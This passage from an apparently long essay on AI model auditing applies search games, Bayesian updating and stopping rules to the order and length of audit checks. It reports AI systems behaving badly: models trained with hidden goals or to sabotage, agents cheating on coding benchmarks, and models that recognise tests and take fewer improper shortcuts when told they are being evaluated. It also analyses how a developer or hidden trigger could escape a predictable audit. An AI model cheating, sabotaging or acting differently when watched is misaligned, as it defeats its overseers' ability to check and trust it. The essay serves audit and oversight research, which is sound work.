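The largest trials of ordering come from software companies and open-source projects, which re-run the same tests after every change to a program. In *Revisiting Test-Case Prioritization on Long-Running Test Suites*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordering methods for long-running test suites, using a dataset of 21,255 builds (versions of a program assembled for testing) and 57,437 test-suite runs. Starting with fast tests that had recently failed worked best, ahead of much more sophisticated methods.

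This is close to the ratio rule, with recent failure as a rough estimate of the chance of finding a problem and running time as *t*. More complex methods may now do better. *DANTE* reports better results than rules based on running time and history, on the Java projects that make up most of the same dataset. Its method adjusts to each project's pattern of failures and fixes, and takes into account which tests are relevant to the latest change.

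These programs change little from one run to the next, so a test that failed yesterday has a good chance of failing today. An auditor of a new AI model has no such record, so the lesson about running time should transfer better than the one about history.

Yu, Fahid and colleagues (2019), in *TERMINATOR*, tried an adaptive order for software testing, using 54 consecutive runs of the web-page tests at LexisNexis, a legal research company whose full suite took about 30 hours. Their program runs tests in batches of ten, chosen at random until a test fails. It then trains a classifier on the tests' descriptions and past results, uses it to choose the next batch, and retrains it as results come in. The program detected failures significantly faster than the other methods they tried, and the extra computing added 0.33% to the suite's running time.

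Even here, the adaptive part begins only after the first failure. The measure also counts failed tests rather than separate faults, so one broken component shared by many pages can inflate it.

Two good orderings of the same checks can find quite different problems early on. Luo and colleagues compared the top tenth of tests chosen by methods that run the program with the top tenth chosen by methods that only read its code. Only 25% to 30% of the faults found were found by both groups. An auditor with two reasonable rankings could alternate between them, which adds little time if they agree and avoids relying on just one if they don't.

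### When an early clue is wrong

An auditor who follows up early results can also pursue a wrong lead. In July 2025, Anthropic described an investigator agent that tried to find the hidden goal of a specially trained model, a task the company had earlier given to teams of human researchers. Under realistic conditions, the agent succeeded 13% of the time. One weakness was that it fixed on an early hypothesis and kept pursuing it. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

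If the runs were independent, four of them would already have a 1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43 chance of including at least one success. So pooling many runs achieved about what four independent runs could, given someone able to recognise the right answer. Either the agents tended to get stuck in the same places or the combining step lost some correct answers, and probably both happened. The pooled version also did more work in total. The result therefore doesn't show that an auditor with a fixed budget should split one long investigation into several short ones, though it does suggest that a second fresh start is worth more than its share of a long run that has stalled. (Anthropic developed the agent on the same puzzle, so both percentages may flatter it.)

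The order of evidence can still affect newer models' answers. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten of these models search small collections of invented documents for an answer. In one experiment, the first page of results always held the same three documents, and Xiao and Yu changed only whether the misleading one or the helpful one came first. Putting the misleading one first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the models, and the result for the tenth was unclear. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

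In another experiment, Xiao and Yu began the agent's history with ten steps of work on a dead end. Compared with a neutral history of the same length, this lowered the likelihood of changing approach by 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. A wrong hypothesis from the user lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points but didn't measurably lower Opus 5's. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one investigator agent holds for another. Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence isn't enough either, since in some cases agents opened more of it and were less accurate.

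These searches were tiny, with documents of about 18 words and sometimes only three tool calls, so the percentages are weak evidence about a real audit. They do suggest a quick precaution. Before the auditor commits many hours to a clue, someone who has not been involved in the search (a colleague or a fresh agent) could read all the evidence at once and say what they conclude from it.

The ratio rule also protects against moving a long check forward because of an exciting clue, which can easily be too weak to justify the change. Suppose a perfect check has cleared C, but the auditor noticed something odd that might be a sign of the trigger in D. If the oddity is twice as likely when D is true as when A or B is, D's weight doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, and its ratio becomes 0.30/8 = 0.0375. That is still below A's ratio of 0.040 and B's of 0.0625. The oddity would have to be more than 3.3 times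 as likely under D as under A or B before D should come next.

### When reading takes longer than testing

Anthropic's breadth-first agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and pursues no single idea very far, which keeps it from fixating on one. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but in doing so it produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person had to read, so human attention became the limiting factor.

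In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and added two harmless models. They then ran a version of the company's automated audit on all five, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. The automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, but a researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

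For the other two saboteurs, the scores and summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but averages hid it among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. At one minute each (an invented figure), 2,100 transcripts would take 35 hours to read, so the researcher could succeed only with a ranking that put the sabotage near the top. Ranking the transcripts by how bizarre the model's behaviour was proved useful. However, the audit did not compare this with reading in random order, and these saboteurs were not trying to escape notice.

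Ranking transcripts by an automated judge's scores doesn't guarantee that an audit will find many real problems. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) deliberately included many transcripts that a scanner had flagged, and still had trouble reaching its target of 100 confirmed violations. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests some signs that take less effort to check, such as runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps or solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. It also recommends reading a few turns on either side of a suspicious moment, which lowers *t* for each transcript.

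Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, measured how much a better reading order can help. Their tool uses a language model to summarise each action of AI coding agents in two lines, then places similar summaries close together on a map. It looks for regions where one group of runs is much denser than the others, for example one model's runs compared with those of several others on the same tasks. The reader starts with actions from those regions, without anyone having to say beforehand what misbehaviour would look like.

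The method was tested on three coding benchmarks. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, agents had copied answers from a project's version history. The third, ImpossibleBench, contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The table gives the average position of the first action that was clearly misbehaviour.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
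| As varied as possible, without comparing groups | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

If reading each action takes a minute, again an invented figure, the reader would find the cheating on ImpossibleBench in 4 minutes instead of an hour and a half, and on Commit0 in 1 minute instead of 6. Reading the most varied selection was slower than reading at random, which is evidence against choosing actions by variety alone. These times don't include the preparation, which involved summarising more than 63,000 actions.

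The method needs a group of runs that mostly lacks the problem, so it fails if every model cheats in the same way. A behaviour that appears in a single run may also be too rare to form a dense region. Still, the method can catch problems that a judge overlooks. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed one of the copying actions as routine until Zhong and colleagues gave it the report describing the trick, so a list ranked by that judge's suspicion could have placed the action near the bottom.

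### No direct comparison of audit orders

No published study appears to compare how long different orders of checks take to find a planted problem in an AI model. *Hodoscope* comes closest, but it orders the reading of finished work and counts actions instead of hours. *AuditBench* records whether an agent succeeded within its budget, but not when. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied an auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power, but did not study order or timing. The case for using the ratio rule in AI audits therefore rests on its proof, how well an auditor can estimate the inputs, and results from neighbouring fields.

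The missing experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could apply ten standard checks to each of *AuditBench*'s 56 models, record whether each check found the planted behaviour and how long it took, and then replay the 560 results in any order, much as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did with their airline trials. That would test fixed orders fairly, but not an investigator who invents the next check after seeing the last result, because the recordings would cover only the ten checks chosen in advance.

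## What order works when the problem may have been concealed?

The ratio rule gives the same order to anyone who starts from the same estimates. In the audit with the ten-hour coding check, a person who can guess the auditor's rough figures can work out that the order will be C-B-A-D, with the search for a trigger (D) last. With a 12-hour deadline, the auditor would run only C and A and never look for a trigger. This predictability does no harm if the problem arose by accident, but someone who planted the problem may have used a trigger because the auditor gives the search for one a low priority.

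An auditor can guard against concealment by choosing the order of the checks partly at random. This takes somewhat longer when the auditor's initial guess about where the problem lies is right, and it doesn't help with a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

### The box-search game

Search theorists treat the problem as a game. A hider puts an object in one of several boxes, and a searcher opens the boxes one at a time until the object turns up. In an audit, each box is a suspicion. Each box takes a known time to search. The hider tries to make the average search as long as possible, and the searcher tries to make it as short as possible. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* traces the game to Bram's work in 1963 and credits Condon and colleagues (2009) with first solving it for boxes with different search times and perfect detection.

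Suppose the hider chooses each place with a probability proportional to the time its check takes, so that *p* = *t*/*H*, where *H* is the total length of all the checks. Every check then has the same ratio of probability to time, and the ratio rule has no preference between them. The average time to detection adds up, for each check, *t*/*H* times the hours spent up to the end of that check. Multiplied out, this contains the square of every duration once and the product of every pair of durations once, whichever of the two comes first. So every order has the same average:

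(the sum of all *t*ᵢ² + the sum of *t*ᵢ*t*ⱼ over all pairs) / *H*.

In the example, the hider would choose A with probability 0.42, B with 0.17, C with 0.08 and D with 0.33. The average is (184 + 196)/24 = 15.8 hours, and no searcher can get a lower average.

The searcher can also keep the expected time to find the problem at or below 15.8 hours, wherever it is hidden, by arranging the checks in a circle, picking the starting check with probability proportional to its time, and working around the circle from there.

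| Order | Probability | A found at hour | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D | 10/24 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| B-C-D-A | 4/24 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| C-D-A-B | 2/24 | 20 | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| D-A-B-C | 8/24 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 8 |
| Average | | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

The columns have the same sum because each again contains the square of every duration and the product of every pair of durations once. For D, for example, each possible starting check contributes its own duration times the total duration of the checks from it through D. Relabelling the circle gives the same sum for any other place.

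Simply shuffling the checks, with all 24 orders equally likely, is slightly worse as a guarantee. The auditor would then need 17 hours on average if the problem is A. (The 15.3 hours given earlier for random order was an average over the original priors, so it guarantees nothing about any one place.)

The fixed order C-B-A-D takes 11.9 hours on average if the prior is right, but 24 hours if the problem is D. Going round the circle takes 3.9 hours longer on average if the prior is right, and 8.2 hours less if the problem is D.

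The same idea works for a known deadline. With 12 hours, the auditor can toss a coin to decide whether to run C and A or B and D. Each pair takes exactly 12 hours, and the auditor has a 0.50 chance of finding the problem wherever it is. No plan can guarantee a higher chance, because A and D don't both fit into 12 hours, and a hider who picks one of those two at random will escape at least half the time. Always running C and A finds the problem with probability 0.60 if the prior is right, but never finds it if the problem is B or D.

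### Using the prior without following it every time

An auditor who partly trusts the prior may not want to give up 3.9 hours. They can compromise by following C-B-A-D four times in five and going round the circle otherwise. This averages 12.7 hours if the prior is right, but a problem in D still takes 22.4 hours.

Randomising only where the prior order leaves something exposed works better. Running C and B first delays the other two checks by only six hours, so the auditor can always do that. The auditor can then play the hiding game with the two long checks, choosing A next with probability 10/18 and D otherwise.

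| Plan | Average if the prior is right | Longest average for any one place |
|---|---|---|
| C-B-A-D every time | 11.9 hours | 24 hours (D) |
| C-B-A-D four times in five, otherwise the circle | 12.7 hours | 22.4 hours (D) |
| C and B first, then A or D at random | 12.7 hours | 19.6 hours (A or D) |
| The circle every time | 15.8 hours | 15.8 hours (all) |

The third plan takes three quarters of an hour longer on average, but it shortens the worst case by 4.4 hours. No other way of mixing the orders gives both a shorter average and a shorter worst case.

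Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024), in *Search Games with Predictions*, worked out the general terms of this trade. Their searcher has a tip that the object is in a certain group of boxes, and the tip may be wrong. Let *c* be the longest average time for any box in the group and *r* the longest for any box at all. They proved that every strategy satisfies

(total time of the group) × *c* + (total time of the other boxes) × *r* ≥ *H* × *V*,

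where *V* is the value of the game without a tip, here 15.8 hours. The best strategies meet this limit exactly. They search the group first with some probability and the other boxes first otherwise, using the circle method inside each part.

The formula shows which tips add little to the worst case relative to the time they can save. If the tip is "B or C", those two checks take six hours and the others take 18, so each hour added to the worst case can save three hours when the tip is right. If the tip is "A, B or C", those three checks take 16 hours and the others take eight, so each added hour can save only half an hour.

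### When checks can miss the problem

If every check has the same detection probability *q*, the solution hardly changes. The searcher draws a starting check as before and keeps cycling through the checks. A full round that finds nothing reduces the weight of every place by the same factor, so the hider's probabilities return to their starting values. Each extra round takes *H* hours, and the value rises by *H*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *q* is 0.5, the value in the example rises from 15.8 to 39.8 hours, well beyond a 24-hour audit.

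Tips become more dangerous, though, because fully trusting a wrong one is like giving the true place a prior of zero, so the search never ends. Even a small probability of searching that way makes the worst-case average infinite, so Angelopoulos and colleagues couldn't simply mix a trusting strategy with a cautious one. They instead give the recommended places a limited number of extra looks and then alternate.

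Suppose there are two one-hour checks, each with a *q* of 0.5, and a tip points to the first. Without the tip, the searcher can guarantee an average of 3.5 hours. Running the first check once before alternating takes an average of 3 hours if the tip is right and 4 if it is wrong. Running it twice before alternating changes these averages to 2.5 and 5, and running it three times changes them to 2.25 and 6. Each extra run saves half as much time as the one before if the tip is right, but adds an hour if it is wrong.

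Different detection probabilities make the game much harder to solve. A natural guess is that the hider should choose each place with probability proportional to *t*/*q*, which gives every first look the same index. For the imperfect checks in the earlier table of repeated looks, the probabilities would be 0.53 for A, 0.13 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.23 for D. The probability for A rises because its check is slow and unreliable.

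The equalising mix is often the hider's best strategy, but not always. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* gives an example with two hiding places, each covered by a one-hour check, where the detection probabilities are 1/2 and 15/16. The equalising mix puts the problem in the place with the weaker check about 65% of the time. But every search order that is best against this mix still takes longer to find the problem there than in the other place, so the hider would do better to use the weaker check's place more often, ideally about 79% of the time.

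Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, developed a program that computes good strategies for both sides to any desired accuracy. It solves a series of simpler games that bracket the game's value more and more closely. They also give bounds that are quick to compute. The value lies between the largest *t*/*q* and the sum of all of them, which in the example means between 20 and 37.9 hours. An exact solution is probably not worth the effort in a real audit, because *q* is itself a rough estimate. A slow, unreliable check is a weak point against a deliberate hider, and improving that check may help more than any change in the order.

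### A developer who knows the audit plan

The game applies best when the developer could have concealed a problem and knows how the audit will run. An outside auditor often has to tell the developer a lot about the audit in advance, because the developer provides the access. The auditor can still draw the order of the checks at the last moment and keep it private. An auditor who needs a dated record of the priors can seal them and publish them after the audit.

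The developer should also have to freeze the version under test before the draw. The upper bound from Clarkson and Lin is the value of a different game, in which the hider may move the object after every failed search. With perfect checks, that value is 24 hours in the example, compared with 15.8 hours when the object has to stay put. If the model keeps changing during the audit, much of the benefit of randomising is lost.

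Random checks can also deter concealment. Concealing a problem is worthwhile only if the gain is greater than the chance of discovery times the penalty. Under the fixed 12-hour plan, a problem in D has no chance of discovery, so no penalty is large enough to deter concealment. Under the coin toss, the chance is 0.50, so any penalty of more than twice the gain is large enough.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, studied this kind of deterrence for benefit claims and loan applications. An authority announces how likely it is to audit each type of claim, and applicants then decide whether to lie. When several responses are equally good for the applicants, the analysis assumes they choose the one worst for the authority. In one example, an honest low claim pays 1, a false high claim pays 2, and an audited liar loses 4. Lying is therefore worth 2 − 4*p* on average,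 where *p* is the chance of an audit, and applicants all switch from lying to telling the truth as *p* rises past 1/4.

With many types of claim, the authority sets the audit rates so that every tempting lie is worth about the same amount *u*:

audit probability = (payment − *u*) / penalty.

Claims that pay more therefore face more audits. This is like the hider's equalising mix with the roles reversed, because the authority sets its audit rates so that no single lie is the best one. Das and colleagues also show that the authority gains nothing by adjusting the rates after seeing all the claims, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. That result is about reacting to claims, so it isn't an argument against following up clues during an audit.

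In the model, an audit always catches a lie, but a check of an AI system can miss one. If a check detects a lie with probability *q*, the chance of discovery is *pq*, and a *q* of 0.5 doubles the threshold in the example to 1/2. The model also requires a penalty that the authority can impose, and an outside evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill may have none.

A developer might also treat the auditor differently from ordinary users, and keeping the order of the checks secret does not prevent that. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, analysed this problem for fairness audits, in which a regulator queries a platform to see whether it gives two groups of people favourable decisions equally often. The regulator tests whether the answers are fair and whether they resemble those of a plausible model for the task.

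If the platform knows which models the regulator considers plausible, it can always pass both tests. At least one of those models must be fair, because otherwise the regulator could have condemned the platform without an audit. The platform can then give the answers that the fair model would give. So the regulator needs private knowledge, such as a set of cases with known correct answers that the platform has never seen.

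Even private cases may not expose all the unfairness a platform hides. In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then increased the number of private cases from 100 to 5,000. This eliminated hidden unfairness in only one of four settings, an easy task in which honest models rarely disagree with the correct answers. In the other three, platforms could still hide some unfairness however many private cases were used. The analysis is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that the platform receives all the questions at once and recognises every one as part of an audit.

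This means that an AI auditor needs to protect the content of the tests and the expected answers at least as much as the order of the tests. Where possible, the auditor should also compare the system's answers during the audit with those that ordinary users get.

### Someone who tampered with the training

A third party who tampered with the training data did so before the audit began and probably never sees its plan, but may know which methods auditors commonly use. The box-search game exaggerates this danger because its hider cares only about delay and can use any box. A real saboteur wants the model to do something in particular, which narrows the possibilities. They would have little reason, for example, to make a model agree with users' errors about geography.

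So the auditor can keep the prior and add the chance of tampering to it. Let *x* be the probability that someone tampered with the model, and assume that anyone who did so gave it a trigger. D's prior becomes 0.15(1 − *x*) + *x*, and the other three priors are multiplied by 1 − *x*. D overtakes A in the ratio order once *x* is above about 0.15. Below that, the auditor can start with C and B and then choose at random between A and D, in case they have underestimated *x*.

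### A model that recognises a test

A model may behave well because it has worked out that it is in a test. This doesn't move the problem to another place on the auditor's list. It lowers *q* for the behavioural checks, whenever they run. A random order has nothing to hide from the model in any case, because each test conversation normally starts afresh and the model doesn't know which check came before or will come next. (Models trained not to admit their behaviour, like those in *AuditBench*, also lower *q*.)

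Anthropic tried to measure how often Claude Mythos Preview recognises that it may be in a test, using a tool that turns the model's activations into short descriptions. It estimates that the model internally represented this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Some sign of it appeared in 7.6% of individual replies, and in most of those the model wrote nothing about it. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, such signs appeared in about 0.3% of replies. The gap suggests that the model could often tell tests from ordinary work, though Anthropic notes that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes work than in routine coding.

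Whether a 29% recognition rate matters depends on how the recognised sessions are distributed. If the model recognises a random 29% of the sessions in a check and behaves perfectly in those, the other 71% can still expose the problem, and a somewhat larger check makes up for the lost sessions. If it recognises every session of one kind, repeating a check made up of those sessions is useless. This is the blind spot *b* from the earlier formula, *q* = (1 − *b*)*v*. Anthropic found that recognition was concentrated in certain scenarios, such as threats to shut the model down or discoveries of wrongdoing during a routine task, but saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in them.

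A more direct test is to suppress the recognition and see what changes. When Anthropic did this to an early version of Mythos Preview, misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often. Deception and power-seeking changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the model wouldn't behave much worse without the recognition. But the suppression was mild, since stronger settings made the model's output degenerate.

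Later models give more reason to worry. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached Anthropic's threshold for test recognition that affects behaviour, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This is a different measure from the 29% for Mythos Preview. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how far, or in which direction, the recognition changes behaviour, which an auditor needs to know to correct *q*.

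peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers one rough measurement. In a test environment that tempts a model to take an improper shortcut, Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference, with 57% of runs before and 53% after. If runs are independent, an auditor needs 8 of them for a 95% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 take the shortcut at the first rate, and 42 at the second. This is a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It still shows how the same check, at the same place in the order, can become five times as expensive.

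Auditors can therefore raise *q* by replaying real work instead of inventing scenarios, suppressing the signs of recognition and repeating the test, or using internal checks that don't depend on the model misbehaving in front of them. Recognition can also change the order of the checks, but only through its effect on *q* in the ratio rule. In the example with perfect checks, suppose the model spots simulated coding tasks, which lowers *q* for A but doesn't affect the internal check for D. A still comes before D unless A's *q* falls below 0.47, in which case the auditor should look for the trigger first.

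## When should the audit stop, and what does finding nothing show?

An audit should stop when no further series of checks is worth the time it would take. If it has found nothing by then, a hidden problem is less likely than it was before the audit, and how much less depends on how good the audit was at finding one. The examples so far have assumed that a problem exists, but in practice there may be none. An auditor who reports finding nothing (as Anthropic's 24-hour review did about coherent misaligned goals) has to say how much reassurance that result provides.

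### How far a null result lowers the probability

If 300 of 1,000 models have a hidden problem and an audit finds such a problem 70% of the time, it catches 210 and misses 90. Audits of the other 700 models also find nothing, provided that the auditor confirms every alarm before reporting it. So 790 audits find nothing, and the probability that a model has a hidden problem after such an audit is 90/790, or about 0.11. If the audit finds problems only 40% of the time, it misses 180, and the probability rises to 180/880, or about 0.20.

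In general, let *p* be the prior probability that the model has a problem, and *F* the chance that the whole audit would find it. Bayes' rule gives

P(problem | null result) = *p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*).

The denominator is the chance of a null result for either reason. Starting from 0.30, an auditor needs an *F* of about 0.88 to lower the probability to 0.05, and nearly 0.98 to lower it to 0.01.

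In the running example with imperfect checks, the best 24-hour plan runs each of the four checks once and has a 0.635 chance of finding the problem if there is one. Suppose the auditor puts the probability of a problem at 0.30 and divides it among the suspicions in the same proportions as before.

| | Suspicion | Before the audit | After a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheats on long coding tasks | 0.120 | 0.074 |
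| B | Favours one party | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| C | Agrees with users' errors | 0.060 | 0.037 |
| D | Reacts to a trigger | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| | Any of the four | 0.300 | 0.135 |

More than half of the remaining probability is on A, because its ten-hour check had only an even chance of success. An auditor who reports only the total hides this from the people who decide what to monitor after release.

The total is also too low if the list is incomplete. If 15% of the original probability belongs to problems that nobody has named and that none of the four checks could find, *F* falls to 0.54 and the probability after a null result rises to 0.16.

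An auditor who is unsure of *F* should use its average. Suppose an audit would find a problem 70% of the time if the model behaves naturally, but only 10% of the time if it recognises the tests, and the auditor thinks the two cases are equally likely. Then *F* is 0.4, and the probability of a problem after finding nothing is 0.20, rather than the 0.11 it would be if *F* were 0.7.

Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to, because the method may be unable to detect the problem. If a second audit with an *F* of 0.7 were independent of the first, two null results would leave a 0.04 probability that the problem exists. But suppose the method has a 0.2 chance of being unable to detect the problem, and otherwise finds it 87.5% of the time, which also makes *F* 0.7. Two null results then leave a probability of 0.08, and further repeats can't lower it much.

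### The silence over Flight 447

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows the harm this mistake can do. Two ships had heard nothing from the flight recorders' beacons, and a first sonar search had also failed. In April and May 2010, French investigators used sonar again, in a rectangle north and west of the plane's last known position. Oceanographers had worked out this rectangle by tracing the drift of bodies and debris backward, and called it a 95% confidence zone. The wreck wasn't there, or in the areas to the south and west that the teams searched next.

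Stone and colleagues, whom the investigators brought in that July, had to decide how much each failed search should count. They used the same formula as above for every possible location, with these chances of detection in the areas searched:

| Failed search | Assumed chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for debris, first six days | 0.3 × the calculated chance |
| Ships listening for beacons, June and July 2009 | 0.77 |
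| Sonar, August 2009 | 0.90 |
| Sonar, April and May 2010 | 0.90 |

They discounted the debris search heavily because, by their calculations, it should have found something sooner. They assigned a 0.7 probability that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons. They also capped every sensor's detection probability at 0.90, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had proved optimistic in past searches.

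The 0.77 for the beacons comes from three judgements. Each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and a ship passing within 1,730 metres of a working beacon had a 0.9 chance of detecting it. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.72. The team gave the first case a weight of one quarter and the second a weight of three quarters.

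From the same figures, the chance that both beacons had failed was 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.16. If the ships had passed over the wreck, they had a 0.23 chance of hearing nothing, which includes the 0.16 chance that both beacons were dead. So even on the team's own numbers, if the ships passed over the wreck and heard nothing, there was about a 70% chance that both beacons were dead.

Suppose the area the ships covered began with half of the total probability (an invented figure). After hearing nothing, a searcher who was sure that both beacons worked would lower that to about 1%. With the 0.77 detection chance, it falls only to 19%, so the area is still well worth searching.

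The wreck lay in a high-probability part of the team's second map, which assumed that both beacons had failed. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators later connected it to a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues think that failing to plan the 2010 search with Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year, though they are not neutral about those methods.

Unlike the ships that listened for beacons, the sonar crews knew their equipment was working, because it picked up objects as small as oil drums. An auditor can get similar evidence by planting a known problem in a copy of the model and running the same check on the copy. If the check misses the planted problem, finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that it has no such problem.

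### When another check is no longer worth its time

Let *V* be the value of finding the problem before release, meaning the harm avoided minus the cost of the repair, and let *c* be the cost of another hour, including any delay to the release. A check pays for itself if *pqV* is greater than *ct*, where *p* is now the current probability of its suspicion, updated for every null result so far. Rearranging gives

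*pq*/*t* > *c*/*V*.

The left side is the ratio from the ratio rule, so the same ranked list determines which check to run next and when to stop. Ross proved in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* that if finding the object is worth the same wherever it is, it is always best either to search the place with the highest ratio or to stop.

After the 24-hour audit in the example finds nothing, the check with the highest ratio is a second look at C, which takes two hours and has a 0.0185 chance of finding the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that the team costs $500 an hour and delaying the release costs $4,500 an hour. The second look is worthwhile if finding the problem would save more than $540,000. If the release doesn't have to wait, the threshold falls to $54,000, so a review that continues after release should run longer.

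For very severe problems, an audit that followed the rule would continue almost indefinitely. If *V* is a billion dollars, another look is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above five in a million per hour. Well before the chance fell that low, the problems the method can't detect would matter more than the number of looks, and the auditor would do better to develop a different kind of check.

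Judging each check separately can also end an audit too soon. Suppose there are two suspicions, at most one of which is true. Each has a probability of 0.15, a perfect check on either costs $10,000, and finding the problem is worth $63,000. The first check has an expected value of $9,450, which is less than its cost, so it doesn't seem worth running. But if it finds nothing, the other suspicion's probability rises to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, and the second check is worth about $11,100. The two checks together have an expected value of $18,900 and an expected cost of $18,500, because the auditor needs the second only 85% of the time. The auditor should therefore compare the value and cost of whole plans, and stop only when no plan is worth more than it costs.

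It is hard in general to know how many checks to look ahead when deciding whether to stop. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* considers a searcher who is penalized for giving up. The object may be in a place that nobody can search, just as an AI system may have a problem that isn't on the auditor's list. The paper shows that, under a condition on the size of the penalty, it is enough to look ahead by as many steps as there are searchable places. With four suspicions, the auditor would consider the next four checks.

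Software companies face a similar choice before every release. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains that S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows treated it in 1988 as a series of decisions that should minimise expected loss. Their 1990 paper, *Some graphical aids for deciding when to stop testing software*, notes that testing longer may mean losing a business opportunity, while releasing too soon leads to unhappy customers and later repairs. It also acknowledges that the earlier solution assumed a known distribution for the rate of finding faults. An auditor of a new AI model seldom knows such a distribution.

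An auditor can instead estimate the chance of another discovery from recent ones. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for image classifiers, where a person has to label each test image to show whether the classifier got it wrong. If a label costs $1 and finding a fault is worth $20, testing should stop when the chance that the next label reveals a fault drops to 1/20. The study ranked 10,000 images by how uncertain the classifier was and compared several ways of deciding when that point had been reached.

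| Stop when | Images labelled | Faults found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate in the last 20 labels is below 5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | $16,552 |
| 50 labels in a row show no fault | 32.9% | 90.1% | $18,272 |
| 100 labels in a row show no fault | 56.1% | 98.8% | $18,015 |
| All images have labels | 100% | 100% | $13,920 |

The first rule stops too early because the rate in 20 labels is below 5% only if none of them shows a fault. That happens 36% of the time even when the true rate is exactly 5%. Waiting for 50 used more labels but gave the best result.

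These rules work only when there are many faults to find and the most likely ones are ranked first. In a search for a single hidden problem, the recent discovery rate is zero from the start, so such a rule would end the audit almost immediately.

An evaluator who wants to measure how often something happens can stop when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that applies this rule. In nine trial settings, it would have cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs while hardly changing the scores. But a series of identical results can make an estimate look precise before a rare event has appeared. By a simple calculation, about 70 trials without a failure give 97% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

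When the measured score is under 1%, optstop requires an interval five times narrower. This stricter requirement applies only at the bottom of the scale, so an auditor should score misbehaviour as 1 and good behaviour as 0. The test items must also be in an order unrelated to their difficulty, so an auditor can't give optstop a list ranked by risk.

### Keeping score while choosing tests

If a system fails only sometimes, the auditor also has to distinguish a real weakness from bad luck. Ordinary significance tests do this if the auditor chooses the cases and their number in advance. At the usual 5% level, a sound system then has at most a 5% chance of failing the test. If the auditor tests 20 groups of inputs at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Recalculating after every case and stopping when the result looks convincing is also unsafe. Zhou,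 Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who does this for long enough is certain to reject a sound system.

They repair this by treating the evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose a developer claims that a system answers correctly at least 85% of the time in every sizeable group of inputs. The auditor starts with $1 and suspects that one group has a rate of only 60%. Each case drawn from that group multiplies the money by

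- 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 if the answer is right
- 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 if the answer is wrong.

If the true rate is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 2.67 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. The running total is an e-process, and the auditor rejects the developer's claim when it reaches $20. Four wrong answers and one right one would be enough, since they turn $1 into about $36.

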